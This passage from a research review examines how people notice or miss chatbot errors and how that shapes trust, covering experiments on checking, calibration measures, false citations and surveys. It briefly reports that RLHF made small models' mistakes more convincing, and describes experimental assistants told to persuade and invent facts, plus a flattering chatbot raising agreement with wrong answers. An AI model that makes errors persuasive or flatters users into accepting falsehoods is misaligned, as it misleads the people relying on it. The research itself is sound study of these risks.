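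Participants said they varied their checking more than they appear to have done in the logs. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, while 33 said they always checked and 51 didn't mention checking. Some of those who opened a page for every question may have found every question doubtful, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that confuse chatbots.

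Opening more non-AI pages didn't predict better answers, possibly because k was low. The chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm them. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000. Many sources give that date for Estonia, but the researchers counted France's decision in 2009 as the first official recognition. Participants who found one source that agreed with the chatbot may have stopped there. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

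Participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate on average. However, they did no better on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the kind of person who uses several tools may explain the difference.

The researchers also tested a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to keep helping. The warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked or on their accuracy. But when the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version significantly more often than with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people rely on wrong answers, especially when they are uncertain.

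The data also fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people more likely to agree with any answer. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement both when the chatbot was wrong (odds ratio 2.1) and when it was right (1.9). Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two are so close that they give little reason to think warmth has a special effect on errors.

### Reviewers who look for errors

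Even people whose task is to find faults can judge an answer by its appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three academics on the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The first round used ten questions about real events, the second seven everyday problems, and the third six questions designed to cause errors, some about things that don't exist.

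The evaluators often treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. Gemini's answer to a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay was 1,551 words long, about four times the length of the shortest answer, but not correspondingly more informative. In the third round, one question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said that the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this.

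The researchers conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This makes sense if checking takes more effort as people tire, and both the evaluators and the two analysts who reviewed their work said the mental load was overwhelming. But the study can't isolate the effect of density, because the questions and rating forms changed in every round. With only three evaluators, the study is better evidence that attentive, well-informed people can miss such errors than of how often they do.

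### False citations in professional documents

Professional work usually passes through several people before it reaches a court or a client, but each may assume that someone else has checked it. In terms of the rule, a reviewer who trusts a colleague sets p low, even if the colleague has trusted a chatbot. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case in which two lawyers were fined over court decisions ChatGPT had invented, the lawyer who signed the filing had not read the decisions. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. They had more to gain from checking, because their client could have lost the argument because of an invented precedent.

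*Plausibility as Failure* cites a similar case from an October 2025 Fortune article, involving a $290,000 report on the welfare system that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. An outside researcher noticed hallucinated material after the report had passed through the firm, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Both cases show that false citations can pass professional review even when the loss from an error is large.

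Known cases don't show how often this happens, because they include only the errors that someone caught. Suppose consultancies deliver 1,000 reports, 50 of them contain an invented citation, and outsiders discover five. If outsiders then check more carefully and discover 20 of the 50, the number of known cases quadruples although the number of errors hasn't changed. Estimating the real rate would require checking a random sample of reports, including those that nobody had complained about. Researchers have done this with AI answers. A study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses it examined, but this doesn't show how many such problems survive in finished professional work.

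Known cases may also mislead readers about which errors go unnoticed. An invented court decision or article is relatively easy to expose because a search for its title finds nothing. A reviewer who checks only that each reference exists could still miss a real source that doesn't support the claim, like the NASA page cited for the first image of an exoplanet.

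## What noticed and unnoticed errors do to trust

If nobody discovers an invented citation in a consultant's report, the client has no reason to trust the firm less. Errors in AI-generated text should likewise lower trust mainly among people who notice them. Park and colleagues make it possible to compare people who noticed errors with people who didn't.

In the experiment on AI reasoning about moral scenes, contradictions and invented details, which most people noticed, reduced trust much more than missing steps did. Before rating their trust in the system, participants also said how far they agreed with the model's verdict. The table also includes the false-alarm rate for intact reasoning and d′, calculated from the published rates.

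| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | d′ | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% (false alarms) | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 2.22 |

Among people who read flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who didn't. Those who missed the error trusted the system about as much as people who read intact reasoning, whose average of 3.23 was not significantly different.

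The 3.23 baseline is slightly low because it includes people who wrongly reported an error in intact reasoning. If they trusted the system as little as those who reported real errors, the rest of that group would average about 3.46. Trust after a missed error would then be a third of a point lower than trust after no error, perhaps because some readers had a vague doubt that they didn't report.

### Did noticing cause the loss of trust?

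Park and colleagues randomly assigned which kind of error each person read, but they couldn't control who noticed it. People who already distrusted AI may have looked harder for mistakes, or may have reported one because they disliked the system. The question about errors also gave everyone a reason to look for one, and it came just before the question about trust.

The verdict is another possible cause. Half of the participants saw the verdict that human annotators had given for the same situation, and the other half saw the opposite verdict.

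| Reasoning | Matching verdict: reported an error | Matching verdict: trust | Opposite verdict: reported an error | Opposite verdict: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People trusted sound reasoning with an unpopular verdict (1.97) much less than reasoning with an invented detail and a popular verdict (3.02). They were also more likely to report errors when the verdict was unpopular, even if the reasoning was sound. Some of those reports are understandable, since an argument probably looks faulty to readers who think its moral conclusion is wrong.

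This matters for the comparison of 1.99 with 3.12, because the people who reported errors had more often seen an unpopular verdict. If trust depended only on the verdict and the groups were of equal size, the averages in the table imply that trust would be about 2.3 among people who reported an error and 2.7 among those who missed it. The verdict could therefore account for about a third of the gap. The rest could come from noticing the error, from earlier attitudes to AI, or from both.

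One row of the table also suggests that noticing an error doesn't always reduce trust. When the verdict was unpopular, removing a step raised the share of people who reported an error from 27% to 48%, yet trust stayed the same. Trust may already have been too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much further.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Of the people who read reasoning with a missing step, 27.5% didn't report an error and also gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. Nearly all of this difference comes from how often people missed each type of error. Among people who missed the error, the share who gave a high rating was 45% for missing steps, 47% for contradictions and 39% for invented details.

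Some readers may have noticed the missing step and filled it in. People often leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention, so a reader who answered "no" to the question about errors was not always inattentive. But missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models, so readers will encounter them more often than the other types of error.

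The same six models also had trouble finding missing steps, catching 30–68% of them compared with 70–94% of contradictions. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but a missing step leaves no sentence to check. When asked generally to look for errors, a model caught 31% of missing steps. When given a list of error types, it caught 79%, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases (d′ rose from 0.3 to 1.6). Asking it to look specifically for missing steps raised the hit rate to 90%, but it also objected to half of the intact reasoning, and d′ was about 1.3.

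Park and colleagues also changed how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" or "definitely".

| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

A confident tone significantly reduced the number of error reports but had no significant effect on trust. The error-report percentages seem to cover both sound and flawed reasoning, since their average is close to the average for all four versions. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to object to anything, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

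The result for trust is consistent with the idea that noticing errors affects trust. Confident wording lowered the rate of error reports by 6.5 percentage points compared with neutral wording. Even if each report lowered trust by the full 1.13 points, confident wording would have raised average trust by only about 0.07 points, far too little for a study of this size to detect.

### When people learn that an answer was wrong

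In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told some participants the right answers and left others to judge for themselves, to test whether discovering errors lowers trust. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these with an AI assistant and could change their answers.

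Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the assistant's answer.

| Last question | Assistant's record | Participants told the right answers | Participants not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
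| One they were unsure about (experiments 1 and 2) | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One they had answered correctly and confidently (experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| One they had answered correctly and confidently (experiment 3) | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who never learned the right answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row at least as readily as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. Those who did learn the answers followed the inaccurate assistant much less. The first two experiments took place at different times with different people, but the third randomly assigned feedback to 420 students, some of whom saw brief hints instead of having conversations. That experiment gives much better evidence than Park and colleagues' comparison does that finding out about errors makes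 people rely on a system less.

Even with feedback, when participants were unsure of their own answer, 61% followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. In the third experiment, the accurate assistant persuaded 67% of people who knew its record and 38% of those who didn't, which suggests that feedback also made it more persuasive.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with people who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore resisted about half of the false arguments, but this didn't make them warier of the assistant later. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a 1-to-7 scale), but by the end they followed both equally.

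One explanation is that users can reject an answer without knowing it was wrong. A student who disagrees with an assistant about physics may suspect that the assistant is right after all. Without confirmation, either of them could be mistaken. Noticing an error may therefore lower reliance only when the user is fairly sure it was an error.

The experiments exaggerate some features of ordinary use. The researchers told the assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts, and no chatbot in normal use is wrong every time. When participants received feedback in the first experiment, an assistant that had been right half the time still persuaded 80% of them, compared with 95% for one that had always been right, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few revealed errors from a mostly accurate chatbot would probably have an even smaller effect.

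### Early failures and late failures

The timing of an error may also matter. *Believe in Artificial Intelligence?*, by Amaro, Barra and colleagues, describes an early 2023 experiment with ChatGPT in which 62 Italian university students were given the correct answers so they could see when the chatbot failed. It correctly answered questions about a number sequence and a character in a novel, but gave false answers to a puzzle about fish in an aquarium and to questions about a character in a Rossini opera.

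Students who saw only correct answers rated their trust at 5.25 out of 7. Those who saw the failures first averaged 4.20, which was significantly lower. Those who saw the failures last averaged 4.99, which was not significantly lower than the first group's rating. The two groups that saw failures had the same tasks in a different order, so the number of errors can't explain the difference between them. Amaro and colleagues suggest that first impressions weigh more than later ones.

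With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust after a late failure. Also, only one of the five items in its trust measure was about trust in ChatGPT's results, while others covered topics such as data protection and usefulness at work. A student could have lost much of their trust in the answers while the overall score fell only slightly.

First impressions might also partly explain the pattern in Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study of machine translation, where trust fell sharply after a clumsy translation and recovered after the next good one. The clumsy translation came after three good ones, so participants already had some reason to treat it as an exception.

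In the pilot, a fluent mistranslation probably reduced trust so little because most participants missed the mistake, even with the correct meaning in front of them. Before participants saw the human version, they answered a question about what the text meant, and the researchers kept only those who had taken in the wrong meaning from the machine translation. After they saw the human version, their average trust in the machine translation went from 3.00 to 3.11, which is no real change. If they had recognised the mistake but not held it against the system as a whole, they should still have trusted that translation less.

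The clumsy translation was so hard to follow that half of the people who had understood all the other translations misunderstood it. They may have lost trust because it was no use to them, not just because it was badly written, and the pilot can't separate these explanations. Jones and colleagues' larger experiments support the pilot's general pattern, since wrong answers did little to reduce reliance until someone pointed them out.

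### How much should one error change a user's mind?

A user can notice an error and still have good reason to change their opinion only slightly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's reactions with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures. If a user starts with the belief that a system is right with probability p₀, and then sees c correct answers and f wrong ones, the rule gives:

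new belief = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

S measures how firmly the user holds the first belief, as a number of earlier answers. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time and S is 10. After one wrong answer, the belief should fall to 8/11, or 73%. For a regular user whose S is 100, it should fall only to 79%. An experienced user whose trust barely drops after a mistake may be following the rule quite closely.

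An unnoticed error can increase trust because the user counts the answer as correct. If the user with an S of 10 misses the error, the belief rises to 9/11, or 82%.

In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, they learned whether it was right and then estimated how likely the system was to be right in future. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. So even errors that people notice may reduce their trust in a system less than they should.

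Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates behind the average didn't change after feedback. When people did change their estimate, they changed it by close to the amount the rule required. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they expected, so an error should be most likely to change the estimate of someone who thinks the system is nearly always right. After allowing for this, people were also slightly more likely to change their estimate after a failure than after a success.

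Participants who left an estimate unchanged didn't necessarily ignore the feedback. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and many may not have bothered to move from 80 to 78. But those who never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds ended up further from the truth than the others, with an average error of 29.5 percentage points compared with 21.1, although they had seen equally surprising results.

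### Excused errors

Many people keep using a chatbot after they notice a mistake. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2024) surveyed 220 people in the UK and US who had received false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 54.1% kept using it, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. The survey probably understates how many people stop, because it included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months.

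The errors that people remembered were often mild. About 54% had received oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones. Someone who receives an oversimplified answer may ask a follow-up question and think no worse of the chatbot. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 of the participants and found that people became more cautious after false answers, but that their trust could grow again as they discovered what the chatbot did well.

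Ryser and colleagues' survey suggests how this caution works in practice. One participant was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed less logical. This is close to the cost rule for deciding when to check. But checking answers that seem less logical gives little protection against fluent, plausible errors, because they seem logical. Other participants went back to ordinary web searches for facts but kept using ChatGPT for other work.

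Some people said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted to relying on its summaries without question. Summaries can easily leave out something important, and a reader would have to go back to the original text to notice.

A human-like manner might make people more forgiving, but the evidence is mixed. In *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025), an online experiment with customer-service chatbots, hallucinations reduced people's satisfaction with the service, but by less when the chatbot seemed more human. In *Who's Bad?* (Hildebrandt, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, human-like design didn't change the effect of errors. It made people less inclined to complain to others, but didn't reduce their anger or frustration. Neither experiment measured trust directly, and a customer may be satisfied with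 a friendly service and still doubt what it told them.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, without telling participants which they had. An AI adviser that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Errors therefore reduced the AI advisers' persuasiveness far more than the human advisers'. This doesn't show that participants forgave humans more readily, because about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Human advisers were also less persuasive to begin with, so they had less influence to lose.

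### Do people confine an error to one topic?

A user who catches a chatbot inventing a legal case might stop asking it about law but still trust it with recipes, an example of what Lee and See call specificity. Trusting it selectively would be sensible if its accuracy in one subject was a poor predictor of its accuracy in the other.

In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust was only partly specific to each task. They used the same system for three tasks, and its accuracy differed in each. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next tended to be 3 to 4 points higher. If this reflects what people learned from the earlier task, a run of grammar mistakes that lowers trust by 20 points would lower trust in the system's travel advice by 6 to 8 points before the user has seen any of that advice. People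 who generally trust automation also started with higher estimates, so the link may partly reflect differences between people.

Distrust can also spread to systems that made no mistake. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Such distrust can be as badly matched to each system's reliability as the trust of people who excuse errors.

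When a model makes an error on one subject, whether users should trust it less on others depends on the cause. A model that gives outdated voting rules may still be good at arithmetic. But if it gave those rules because it tends to guess when it doesn't know, it probably guesses about other subjects too, and users should be more careful with all of them. Users can't tell from a fluent, plausible error whether the model was guessing.

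### Errors that come to light later

In most of these experiments, people learned about an error within minutes. Outside the laboratory, they may not find out for months, if ever. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice come late and depend on many other things. Someone who doesn't get a job after following a chatbot's advice can't easily tell whether the advice was bad.

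Discovering an error late could damage trust more than noticing it at once. Martindale and Carpuat describe a face-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a computer suggested answers. People's trust fell much further when they accepted a wrong suggestion and then learned the truth than when they rejected it. In Biswas and colleagues' data, by contrast, people changed their estimates about equally often whether or not they had relied on the system's answer. But that comparison combines correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't rule out a stronger reaction to errors that people had accepted.

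A late discovery can also change how people see earlier answers. Two participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey seem to have lost trust when it showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The other had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

The rule for updating beliefs shows why this reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a user starts out 70% confident in a chatbot, with an S of 10, accepts 40 answers without checking them, and counts them all as correct. Confidence rises to 47/50, or 94%. The user then learns that one of the 40 was wrong. If the other 39 still count as successes, confidence falls only to 92%. But the user never checked those 39, and the discovery shows that a wrong answer can look just like a right one. If the user stops counting them as evidence,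 only the known failure is added to the starting confidence, which falls to 7/11, or 64%.

The same discovery can therefore reduce trust in a chatbot by two points or by thirty, depending on what the user concludes about the answers they never checked. This may partly explain why some people in Ryser and colleagues' survey reported a significant loss of trust while others reported none. None of these experiments followed the same people over weeks of use. Researchers could test the idea by letting people use a chatbot for a month and revealing the same error to some of them immediately and to others at the end. After each reveal, they would ask how many of the earlier answers the person still believed.

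## How far perceived reliability departs from actual reliability

A user who accepts wrong answers will think a chatbot more reliable than it is, unless they also doubt enough of its correct ones. Let e be the share of a system's statements that are wrong, h the user's hit rate and f the user's false-alarm rate. The user rightly flags a share e × h of all the statements and wrongly flags a share (1 − e) × f. The error rate that the user experiences, written q here, is the sum:

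q = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a system gets 20% of its statements wrong, and the user flags 30% of the errors and 5% of the correct statements. The user then flags 10% of all statements (6% that are wrong and 4% that are correct), so a system that is right 80% of the time seems to be right 90% of the time.

The result changes with the rates that Park and colleagues found for missing steps, a hit rate of 39.4% and a false-alarm rate of 15.5%. For the same system, the user now doubts about 20% of statements (q = 0.079 + 0.124), which almost exactly matches the actual error rate. Yet the user misses about 60% of the errors, and about 60% of the statements they doubt are correct.

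A user's impression of the error rate is accurate when missed errors and false alarms are equally common. This happens at a true error rate of f / (1 − h + f), which is 6.7% for the first user and 20.4% for the second. Users overestimate the reliability of systems with error rates above this value and underestimate the reliability of those below it.

| True error rate | Experienced by the first user (h = 30%, f = 5%) | Experienced by the second user (h = 39.4%, f = 15.5%) |
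|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| 40% | 15.0% | 25.1% |

Both users would have trouble choosing between systems. A system that is wrong 40% of the time makes twenty times as many errors as one that is wrong 2% of the time, but to the second user it seems to make only about one and a half times as many. The formula is equivalent to q = f + e × (h − f), so each extra percentage point of real errors adds only h − f points to the experienced rate, and if h equals f, the experienced rate is the same for every system.

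### When the obvious errors disappear first

Updates to a system may remove obvious errors before subtle ones. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the remaining errors are harder to spot, so the share the same user catches falls from 60% to 20%. For simplicity, assume this user never doubts a correct answer.

| Per 100 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 10 |
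| Errors the user notices | 12 | 2 |
| Errors the user misses | 8 | 8 |
| Perceived reliability | 88% | 98% |
| Actual reliability | 80% | 90% |

The system has improved, but the user accepts as many wrong answers as before. They now miss four errors for every one they notice, up from less than one. The numbers in this model are invented, and the result doesn't require users to become less alert when errors are rare, which could further reduce the share of errors they catch.

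A more realistic version of the example uses the hit rates that Park and colleagues reported, 69% for contradictions and 39% for missing steps. Suppose a system makes ten errors of each kind, and its successor makes only the ten missing-step errors. The number of errors users notice would fall by about 64%, from 10.8 to 3.9, while the number they miss would fall by about 34%, from 9.2 to 6.1.

Park and colleagues didn't compare older models with newer ones. The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF made small models' mistakes more convincing. This shows that training can make errors harder to notice, but not that errors have become harder to notice with each new generation of commercial systems.

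### Calibration error and AUC

The formula treats every judgement as yes or no. Researchers can learn more by asking people how likely each answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%, and scoring the replies in two ways.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by the confidence that people gave them, find the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences:

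ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose three users rate the same ten answers, of which six are correct.

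| User | Confidence ratings | Average confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% for every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 95% for the six correct answers, 85% for the four wrong ones | 91% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 90% for five answers (four correct), 70% for the other five (two correct) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Cleo's confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and 30 points too high in the second, an average of 20 points, or 0.20. There are 24 ways to pair one of her correct answers with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs and ties in ten. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

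Ana knows exactly how reliable the system is overall but doesn't know which answers to check. Ben trusts it far too much, but he would find every error by checking the four answers he rated lowest. Ben's knowledge is more useful than Ana's for someone who has time to check only a few answers.

### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures to compare people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own. In their main experiments, 301 participants in the US each rated 40 answers. For each one, they read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw short trivia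 answers from a small version of GPT-4o.

The participants never saw the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured it as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' default style. The table's results for wording that matched the model's confidence come from a second experiment.

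| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

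People who read the models' default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities distinguished them much more accurately on the same questions, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had.

The calibration gap was large for the two older models, mainly because people overestimated them. It was small for GPT-4o, but people still overestimated that model, and its own probabilities were also off because it was somewhat underconfident. On a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, people scored 0.084 and the model 0.008.

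The choice of questions probably made the overestimates larger. To cover every level of model confidence evenly, the researchers included more hard questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of the trivia questions they used, compared with 85% of the larger set they drew from. Someone who always estimated the model's accuracy at 80% would overestimate it on the questions used and underestimate it on the larger set.

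Most participants knew little about the subjects they were asked about. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

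Marcoccia and colleagues found a much larger mismatch on their film questions, which they chose because the AI got them wrong. People with AI advice answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, yet were much more confident. This shows how wide the gap can become on the questions a model handles worst, but it doesn't measure the typical gap.

### Longer explanations of the same answers

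In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The shortest length was a single sentence with no reasoning, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. Different participants saw different versions of the explanation for the same question, so harder questions in one group can't explain the results, although they could in Friedman and colleagues' study of length.

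People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the longer explanations raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and didn't help people tell which were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

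### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People's ratings varied with the confidence expressed in the model's answers. Ratings were lowest for "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model used each phrase only when its probabilities justified it. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to probabilities of 65% or less and "sure" to those above 75%.

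The researchers tested this by reanalysing the second experiment, without building a chatbot that did it. They kept only the ratings for which a participant had happened to see the right phrase. In these ratings, people's calibration error was lower and their AUC higher than with default wording, for all three models. For GPT-4o, people's calibration error was also lower than the model's own.

These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data used to measure the gains. Averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, so slightly more than half of the improvement remained. Another experiment, with 81 people and less formulaic wording, also found clear gains.

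Participants could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but this didn't lead to better answers because they still didn't know what was right. Outside an experiment, they could have looked it up.

Recent research suggests that models have information about their accuracy that their text doesn't convey. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict how often it would answer a question correctly, even when nobody had asked the model about its confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) had raters score the text of 5,620 responses and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When a question left out necessary information, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%, but the models hedged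 their wrong answers no more often.

Asking a model how sure it is may not close the gap between perceived and actual reliability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should total 100%. They totaled 135% to 243% when the user appeared to have proposed the answer, and 198% to 315% when the model did. A chatbot that based its wording on such figures would sound too confident.

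### Surveys of news and health users

Surveys cover many more people than experiments but rarely check the AI answers those people received. In a May 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the BBC and Ipsos report *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), just over a third of respondents, and about half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise information accurately. One participant in the accompanying focus groups thought AI should "give out the right answer no matter what".

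In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how four AI assistants answered questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of the responses. This figure isn't directly comparable with the trust survey, which counted people rather than answers. Someone who "trusts" AI summaries might expect 99% of them to be accurate, or 75%. The 45% also includes faults other than wrong facts. Sourcing problems affected 31% of responses, and accuracy problems 20%.

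Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* comes closer to measuring how often users encounter errors. In its August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults, about half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Another 22% said they rarely or never did, and 29% weren't sure.

If the journalists' 20% applied to these users, someone who had read 20 answers would have read about four with an accuracy problem, and would have had only about a 1% chance of reading none. Many of the 22% have therefore probably read inaccurate answers without noticing. Others may have read very few answers, since most people who get news from chatbots do so rarely. Some of the errors people reported may not be real, because a correct but unwelcome story can also seem inaccurate.

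Only 24% of these users found it easy to tell what was true, while a third found it difficult and 42% weren't sure. The people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) sounded more confident, and most thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar subjects. One sometimes noticed errors because an answer seemed "a weird way to say it", but that wouldn't help someone spot an error in normal wording. Neither study tested whether people were as good at this as they thought.

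People who have used AI for health information trust it far more than people who haven't. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* surveyed 1,343 US adults in early 2026 and found that 29% had used AI for physical health advice in the past year. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 69% of adults who had used AI for health information trusted it to be reliable on physical health. Among those who hadn't used it for physical health, the figure was 18% (Medical Economics, 2026).

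Users may trust AI more than non-users do because its answers turned out to be good, because people who already trusted it were more likely to try it, or because they mistook its errors for correct answers. The poll didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether users or non-users judge AI's reliability more accurately. As many as 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers on physical health, but a patient can be satisfied with a clear, reassuring answer that is wrong.

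### When people underestimate a system

The non-users in the health poll may well underestimate AI. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them give possible inaccuracy as a reason. Their opinion must come mainly from what they have heard, and AI errors such as invented court cases are more likely to make the news than correct answers.

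Users can also underestimate a system if they doubt too many of its correct answers. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, readers who saw no warning flagged 25% of the subtle errors and 9% of the correct answers. At those rates, any system that is wrong less than about 11% of the time would seem less reliable than it is. One that is wrong 4% of the time, as recent models are on some tests, would seem wrong almost 10% of the time.

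People probably reject few correct statements in ordinary use. Participants in an experiment reject some partly because the researchers have asked them to judge every statement, while someone reading about train times rarely stops to wonder whether each sentence is true. If readers never reject correct statements, the error rate they perceive is e × h, where e is the true error rate and h is the share of errors they notice, so it cannot exceed the true rate. Participants in experiments could therefore underestimate the reliability of accurate systems that ordinary users overestimate.

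### Trust in an answer and trust in the system

Studies of trust measure different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked about each answer, Park and colleagues asked about the system after a single piece of reasoning, and the BBC survey measured trust in AI summaries in general. The replies can reasonably differ, since a user may think a chatbot is right 90% of the time and still doubt its latest answer.

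A clue in an answer can give a user reason to trust it less than they trust the system overall. Suppose a user expects 90% of a system's answers to be correct, then notices something odd that is three times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. The odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the user's confidence in it should drop to 75%. A fluent, plausible error contains no such clue. A user who doesn't know the subject can then rely only on their trust in the system, so any mistake in their estimate of its reliability carries over to their confidence in the answer.

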